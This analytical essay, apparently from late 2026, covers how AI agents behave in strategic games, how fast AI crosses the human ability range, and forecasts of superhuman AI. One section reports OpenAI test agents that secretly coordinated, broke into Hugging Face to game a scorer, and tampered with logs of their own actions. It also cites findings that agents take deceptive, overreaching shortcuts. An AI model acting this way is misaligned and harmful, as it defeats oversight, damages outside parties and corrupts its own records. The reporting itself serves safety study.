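Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied how models' behaviour changes over a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and can put any number into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains 0.6. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the model's size. The models also did not defect in the last round, even when Teo told them it was the last. Teo used small open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, so the result may not apply to current systems. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, clearly notices a last round.

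Teo also describes an experiment on how many steps ahead players think. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, one who expects others to reason that way should pick 22, and the next step gives about 15. People's first guesses cluster near 37, while leading models in one study guessed around 18. The models reasoned more steps ahead than people do, which can make them lose against people.

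AI models differ from human players in different ways. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies of models in strategic games, each of which found some measurable difference from people. GPT-3.5 was fairer than people when dividing money, whereas several later models were closer to the self-interested player of economics textbooks. Research that Teo reviews found that the results can also change with the wording of the instructions. Basing rules for AI traders on how one model played one version of a game would be risky.

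### Whether the character lasts

If post-training mostly selects a character from human text, much more of it might eventually produce something other than such a character. Marks and colleagues expect that this could happen, especially if developers train AI on work with no human equivalent, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They did not find their account any worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's researchers were judging AI assistants that include their own company's. But they also see far more of these models than most outsiders do.

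Affonso's figures show how much one trait can change between releases. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations. On these figures, defection rises from 49.7% in GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% in GPT-5 Mini, slightly less than double, so Affonso is mistaken in writing that a company moving from one to the other would face 33 times as much defection.

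Doubling is still a large change for a customer who expects the same product with better skills. Newer training probably doesn't simply make models more selfish, since the two companies' models show opposite trends. Larger models also cooperated more than smaller ones from the same company, with GPT-5.4 cooperating at a rate of 48.4%. But Teo cites two studies in which models trained for reasoning contributed less to a common pot than other models.

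Evidence from real work is less encouraging. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Many students have felt the urge to fake a result, so this behaviour doesn't show that the agents have lost their human-like character. It may be how a human-like character behaves when training rewards it for high scores.

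### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A month later, AI agents trying to pass a test attacked another company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program. By accident, perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to leave each other messages and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

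OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

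The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Early on, they worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the task, but they expected the scorer to check their methods and disqualify them. They hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60, and 21 wanted to help other agents. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer did not check methods, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

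Much of the agents' behaviour looks human. They divided up work, set up mailboxes, and developed rules about who owned a project and who could veto a step. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group. One agent that had promised to run such experiments tried to put it off for two hours, until another agent reminded it of the promise. In reply to a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of the investigators said excitement seemed common in the agents' reasoning, but the team had not studied emotional language systematically.

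The agents were more willing to help than people are in Teo's game. Human players contribute less as a game continues, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding among the agents. This may be partly because about 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal model. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much came from human text and how much from later training.

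The agents acted in larger numbers and at greater speed than a human group would. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, the group began signing messages cryptographically within about an hour. During the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly took part. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, which is reasonable only if they are all reading the board continuously. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

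The precise numbers make these findings look more certain than they are. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not check its classification of motives in detail, and they could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any other important removals.

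### What carries over to institutions

The agents did respond to the threat of disqualification, by spending days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Disqualification would have set back their own goal, which is the kind of penalty that Arbel and colleagues want the law to use. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful alterations, all of them small tests. People who fear discovery also hide evidence, so penalties work on people or AI agents only if someone can protect the evidence.

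Punishment is harder to carry over from people to AI. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, which stops that model from doing the same thing again, but this will deter later models only if they learn about it and care. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's plans under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response, none of which requires an AI to fear punishment.

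Institutions also rely on people who report their colleagues' wrongdoing. If each of 700 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a crime, the chance that at least one would report it is 99.9%. None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it, and some of those saw no obvious way to do it. A reporting channel might therefore help, but a thousand instances of one model do not make a thousand independent decisions about whether to report. Agents can still betray each other when their interests conflict, as the broken price agreements in the vending-machine tests show. Offering leniency to the first agent that confesses might work on those agents but fail on a group that wants the same thing.

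Some norms did have an effect. One agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, and asked the group for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected was the one that had found the way into Hugging Face. Hadfield wants AI to learn norms by watching what a group punishes, but this group would have taught a newcomer that deceiving a stranger by email was wrong and that breaking into a company's servers was fine. Groups of people have also talked themselves into strange moral distinctions. Sharing this human tendency doesn't make an AI safer, particularly if hundreds of copies can adopt such a distinction in a morning.

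Laboratory games can't show how an AI would use power. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, the most a player can gain by betraying a cooperator is two extra points, and the other player is still there for the next round. In these games, neither side can take everything the other owns and end the game permanently, which is the choice that matters most in Salib and Goldstein's model.

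## Records of how fast AI passes through the human range

If AI might one day be able to take what people own, the time it spends near human ability before then matters. For a single task, researchers can measure how long AI takes to get from a beginner's level to that of the best person, and then to become clearly superior, for example by winning almost every game against the champion. Courts and companies have time to adapt if progress from beginner to champion takes decades, but probably not if it takes months.

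### Yudkowsky's scale of minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, gives a reason to expect AI to pass through the human range quickly. He argues that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other people. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and much more space to the right. He places the idiot and Einstein close together because their brains have the same parts and differ at most in minor ways. He adds that even Einstein's brain was badly suited to physics, since evolution shaped it for hunting and arguing over how to share meat. People need their full concentration just to multiply two three-digit numbers. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the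 right.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that AI will not necessarily pass through the human range almost at once just because human brains have similar designs. The group explains why in *The range of human intelligence*. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation between people, two brains can have nearly the same design and perform very differently. Breaking a random part can ruin a machine, but that does not make the machine easy to design, or easy to improve by adding a random part. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one, but that does not make it easy to turn an AI at the level of a dead person into one at the level of a living person.

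Attempts to measure the human range directly give conflicting answers. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. A comment in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites a 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, in which the best person in a thousand was often only two or three times as good as the worst, across abilities that included running. Both could be right. If a research project has eight steps and one scientist is a third better than another at each of them, the advantages could multiply:

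(4/3)^8 ≈ 10

The human range can be narrow for simple abilities and wide for work that depends on them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale. If they can't, the distance between Einstein and anyone else can't be measured. AI Impacts concludes that differences between people reveal very little about how fast AI will improve. The history of actual programs is better evidence of that speed.

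### Chess, draughts, Go and photographs

In 2020, AI Impacts published estimates of how long AI had taken to cross the human range on several tasks. In all four cases below, AI had reached the top of the range by 2017, before today's language models existed.

| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years between | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 | Still improving in 2020 |
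| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Perfect play from the opening position in 2007 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | A much stronger version within months |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower improvement up to 2020 |

Chess has the best data, because players have numerical Elo ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has a rating of about 800 and the highest human rating on record is 2882. The estimate that a program played at 800 in 1957 is poorly sourced. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, and by July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger one can expect to score

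1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The best program of 2020 was 676 points above the best human, so it could expect about 98% of the points. This is approximate, since programs and people earn their ratings in separate competitions.

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the level of the best human players. They gained about 43 rating points a year on the way from beginner to champion and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. This is evidence against human level being a natural stopping point, at least in chess.

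In 1994 the draughts program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that researchers showed in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Tinsley may therefore have been close to the best anyone could do against a strong opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many important tasks to have a limit like this. A draughts program could still get better at beating weaker players, though.

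AI took more than thirty years to cross the whole human range in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). It spent most of that time in the lower part of the range, and MIRI points out that it crossed the professional range in only about a year. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 then won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top player in May. A forecast based only on the thirty-year average would have badly underestimated how fast AI improved once it reached the professional level.

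The three years AI took to cross the human range in image recognition may be misleadingly short. The test asks for the category of a photograph and allows five guesses. Five people recruited by AI Impacts had a median error rate of 19%, and the better of two people who had trained for the task had an error rate of 5.1%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that the leading programs had error rates of 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. But nobody devotes a career to this test as people do to chess, so the best humans could do much better than the trained person did. Programs also took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level.

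AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the computer game StarCraft. All of these tasks except image recognition are games, and AI took decades to cross most or all of the human range in each game. This counts against the idea that the human range is always narrow.

It would be a mistake to treat these periods as fixed, however, because they depend on how quickly developers' resources grow. Suppose that chess programs had improved through hardware alone, with computing power per dollar growing 1.5-fold a year, the present rate that Genewein and colleagues use. Over 49 years it would have grown

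1.5^49 ≈ 400 million times

The same increase would take less than nine years at the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI today. Chess programs also benefited from better algorithms, so this is only an illustration of how quickly AI could cross even a very wide human range.

### How METR measures time horizons

General-purpose models have no equivalent of a chess rating. METR instead measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR researchers timed people with relevant expertise and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. For each model they fit a curve that predicts success from task length. One way to write it is

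P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks that take 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A curve through both points gives β of about 0.8 and a success rate of roughly 26% on eight-hour tasks. A model can therefore succeed at some tasks longer than its time horizon and fail at some shorter ones. The horizon measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can run.

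*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

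The one-hour and 27-hour horizons do not form a single trend, because METR measured them with different tasks. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours. The change in tasks partly explains this discrepancy. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they could not show how well a model handled a week's work.

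Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks and a language model's estimates of how long people would take to do them. It gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure, but its doubling time of 4.8 months was fairly close to METR's.

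ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a similar pattern after re-analysing METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The rate of growth is therefore better established than any particular horizon, though ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the rate too.

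The growth has also lasted longer than some expected. A commentary on the January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, put progress at about tenfold a year and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers became unable to shift more of their computing power into reinforcement learning (training by reward). Doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year, so progress had not slowed by November 2026.

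### Mathematics at the top of the range

Time horizons compare AI with skilled workers, whereas the mathematical results of 2026 compare it with the best mathematicians in the world. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems have known answers. Sixteen months later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In less than a year and a half, AI had therefore gone from the level of the best school students to beyond what any mathematician had achieved on precisely stated problems.

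djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The AI results were not mainly lucky searches for counterexamples, either. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

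Not all of these results measure the ability of a single system. OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. Credit for the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger proof, produced with heavy AI assistance, that the equations can break down without any outside force.

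OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of what one system can do. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that a model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced 372 results. OpenAI counted 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It withdrew three proofs early on and repaired fourteen. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computation on average, which is too little for another group of 10,000 agents. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. An earlier set of ten results cost a similar amount per problem. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 for all ten. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

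The model still produced nothing for more than 90% of the problems. A human mathematician would also have failed on nearly all of them, and would have needed far more than three hours per attempt. A single system is already superhuman at this kind of work, and it is fast and cheap enough to try thousands of problems to find the ones it can solve.

People had a larger role in the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the mathematics and then moving to another where combining two ideas looked possible. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026)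 reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

No person has read the whole argument. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Some of the ideas in these proofs came from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He had used the technique in a paper with Sabine Braun, and he called the solutions deeply creative. The reuse of a human technique fits the idea of an abstraction barrier, under which AI can only recombine human concepts.

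### Work without a checkable answer

AI has a much weaker record on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, METR staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that these failures were unsurprising. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness could be temporary.

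Horizons on real work may also be much shorter than those on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Such a gap is plausible because a real project is messier than a test, and one step that an AI does badly can spoil the steps it does well.

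Naam found that the gap between the two kinds of horizon was widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This is a more serious objection to using METR's trend as a guide to ordinary work than the size of the gap. If both horizons grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of only about 18 months, or roughly five doublings of 3.6 months each. But the internal figures cover only a few months, and companies may give a better model harder work, which would make its progress look slower.

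People still do much of the research at AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The human share limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did a share s of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go faster by a factor of

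1 / (1 − s)

With AI doing 26% of the work, research is only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed and 90% to make research ten times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) nonetheless concludes that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's interval as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI must also be speeding up work that people lead. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

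### Slow adoption and limited ability

AI is also far from routine in most jobs. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. These figures don't necessarily mean that AI is not very capable, because daily use also depends on factors such as employers' rules, the cost of reorganising work, and how many people have mainly physical jobs.

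A better test keeps the task fixed. If an AI drafts a certain type of contract as well as a firm's lawyers in a blind comparison and the firm still doesn't use it, the obstacle is adoption. If the firm gives up after a month's trial because the contracts contain errors, the obstacle is ability. Gallup's figures can't be used to tell these cases apart. Naam's comparison comes closer, because OpenAI and Google have strong reasons to use their own models and easy access to them, so short horizons there probably reflect limits in the models' ability.

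AI's abilities can also grow much faster than their practical effects. Chess programs have been better than any person since 2006, but this has had little effect on most people's work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas.

Slow adoption only partly protects plans that rely on AI staying near human level. It gives workers and regulators more time, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but a company can run thousands of agents in a data centre while most employees elsewhere never use a chatbot. The attack on Hugging Face did not depend on how many people used AI at work. Surveys of how many employees use AI provide little evidence of how many AIs are running or how capable they are.

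### Finished climbs and unfinished ones

The historical cases have a selection bias. The table lists completed crossing times, so it leaves out tasks on which AI stalled before reaching the top of the human range. When AI Impacts wrote about the human range, it put robots at the "fumbling and slow" end for handling objects and thought nobody expected them to reach normal human ability soon. Including such cases would make the climb look less inevitable. The mathematical results have a similar bias towards problems with precise statements and checkable proofs.

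Still, the records refute the claim that AI cannot surpass the best people at demanding intellectual work, since one clear counterexample is enough. They cannot show that AI will surpass people at everything, because an AI that succeeds at proving theorems may still choose poorly which experiment to run. They also provide little evidence about how an AI behaves.

If there were a real limit near human level, newer models would keep improving on tasks with checkable answers, but their scores for judgment would level off close to those of good human experts. METR found that scores on some hard-to-score tasks were still below the experts' and rising, which does not fit that pattern, though they could level off later. METR could help settle the question by repeating its test-design exercise with each new model, using the same judges and not telling them which designs came from people.

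## Surveys and forecasts of how long AI would stay near human level

It could take years to see whether AI's scores for judgment level off, so anyone making plans now has to rely on forecasts. Most forecasts are about when AI will reach human level, but people often quote them as if they also covered how long it will stay there. AI could reach human level in 2028 and remain there for twenty years, or reach it in 2050 and be far ahead of people six months later. If legislators need five years of experience with human-level AI to write good contract law for it, the near-human assumption would be useful to them in the first case but not in the second, even though the second gives them 22 more years of notice.

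### What AI researchers expected

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (online in 2025) reports a survey of researchers that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that AI could already do most jobs as well as a typical person, and then estimate the chance that AI which "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The thirty-year median was 90% among people from a conference on AGI and 50% among the most cited AI researchers.

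AI Impacts has put a similar question to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The wording hardly changed between rounds, so the answers are comparable (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). In the 2016 round, researchers estimated the chance that AI would "perform vastly better than humans in all tasks" two years after high-level machine intelligence (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compare the medians from three rounds.

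| Survey | Participants | Vastly better within 2 years | Vastly better within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 60% |

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part, and only about 280 of them answered this question, because each participant saw only some of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the journal version of the study, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, though people who didn't respond could still hold different views.

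The 2023 medians imply that AI would stay near human level for a long time. A researcher who gave the median answers would see a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty. If the chance is the same in each year after the second, given that vastly better AI has not yet arrived, it is just under 3% a year, and the total chance reaches 50% after about 22 years.

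But AI Impacts starts the 22 years at high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By then, AI would already have overtaken the best people at everything. The surveys therefore show how long researchers expect AI to be somewhat better than everyone, which is no help to a plan that depends on AI being about as good as a typical employee.

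Researchers may also not have thought very hard about the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence came forward by 13 years, to 2047, while the answers about the interval did not change. Researchers may have had good reasons to change one view and keep the other, or 10% may simply be what people write when something seems unlikely. The 2023 survey gives some support to the second explanation, because the date for full automation depended heavily on the wording. The 50% date was 2047 when the question was about every task, but 2116 when it was about every occupation.

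### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel adds

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their April and May 2026 forecasts for an AI that beats the 90th percentile of professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

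The experts' median date of 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. An earlier figure from the panel, 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, caused more serious confusion because many readers would have taken it for the probability of rapid progress. According to a correction to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it was the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to choose that description.

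The institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, but not how long AI would then stay near human level. In the same survey, it asked for the first year in which a commercial AI would beat the best people at the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Subtracting one median date from the other would not give a reliable interval, because different panellists may have given the two medians. The institute could avoid this problem by asking each panellist for the interval directly.

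The median also hides a lot of variation between forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### How a takeoff model produces an interval

A takeoff model calculates the interval from assumptions about AI research rather than from survey answers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Suppose that AI and human researchers contribute equally at first, and that AI's contribution then grows 25-fold a year, the paper's estimate for the AI "population". After one year, total effort would be 13 times as large. Human researchers alone,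 with their effort growing 4% a year, would need about 65 years to reach the same increase.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technology in less than a decade. To turn extra effort into an interval, a model also needs the distance to be covered and the progress that each unit of effort buys. One simple version is

T = D / s, with s = L^a C^(1−a)

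where T is the interval and D is the number of years that the journey from human level to superintelligence would take at the old pace. The speed-up s depends on L, the increase in research labour, and C, the increase in computing power for experiments. The exponent a says how much labour matters compared with computing power.

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. That would be roughly a thousandfold increase, so let L be 1,000. Let the journey take ten years and the supply of computing power stay fixed, so that C is 1. The table gives the interval for two values of a, with and without diminishing returns.

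| | Labour matters as much as computing power (a = 0.5) | Labour matters much less (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Research stays equally hard | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| Each year's worth of progress is 20% harder than the last | 10 months | 6.5 years |

These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast. They leave out the feedback from better AI researchers, which would shorten the interval, and the time that large training runs take, which would lengthen it. Nobody knows which column is right, and the difference between four months and six and a half years could determine whether a new regulator has time to act. The distance D is just as uncertain.

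The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model, built around milestones. One is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the model used to forecast this milestone from METR's time horizons. They came to see this as a huge weakness, since it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The model also tracks "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, which matters more when computing power is scarce.

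### What forecasters said in November 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that two more milestones would come close together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. A company would do better relying on this system alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the superhuman researcher comes first, even the most cautious forecaster gives at least a 35% chance that AI will move from the first milestone to the second by the end of 2027.

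Lifland and colleagues drew mostly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's central figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace, so AI's contribution alone would give a pace of

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times the old one. This is a larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also need computing power. With a = 0.5 in the simple model, they would have to become about 2.9 times as productive.

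Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model's runs that matched the new figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. This is a sensible way to update the forecast if the 1.7 figure is right, but if it is too high, they have selected the runs with the most extreme assumptions to match an error. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

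Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who wrote with Trammell about capital, has also changed position. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

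Patel's main reason is an analogy with AI's recent progress in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI developers need these abilities much less than mathematicians do, because they mainly want methods that work. A long list of small improvements would be enormously valuable to them even if nobody learned any theory from it.

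This is a good reply to Ord, but checking a proof usually takes far less computing power than testing a new training method. And a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. AI could therefore generate far more ideas than anyone has the computing power to test.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power, and progress speeds up so much that, for example, ten years of it fit into six months. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

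Erdil's forecast allows for more than a decade in which AI does much, but not all, of the work people do now, while Kokotajlo's allows for a year or two. Both forecasters think even a 20% chance is enough to require a serious plan.

Other forecasts are spread around these two. Paul Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

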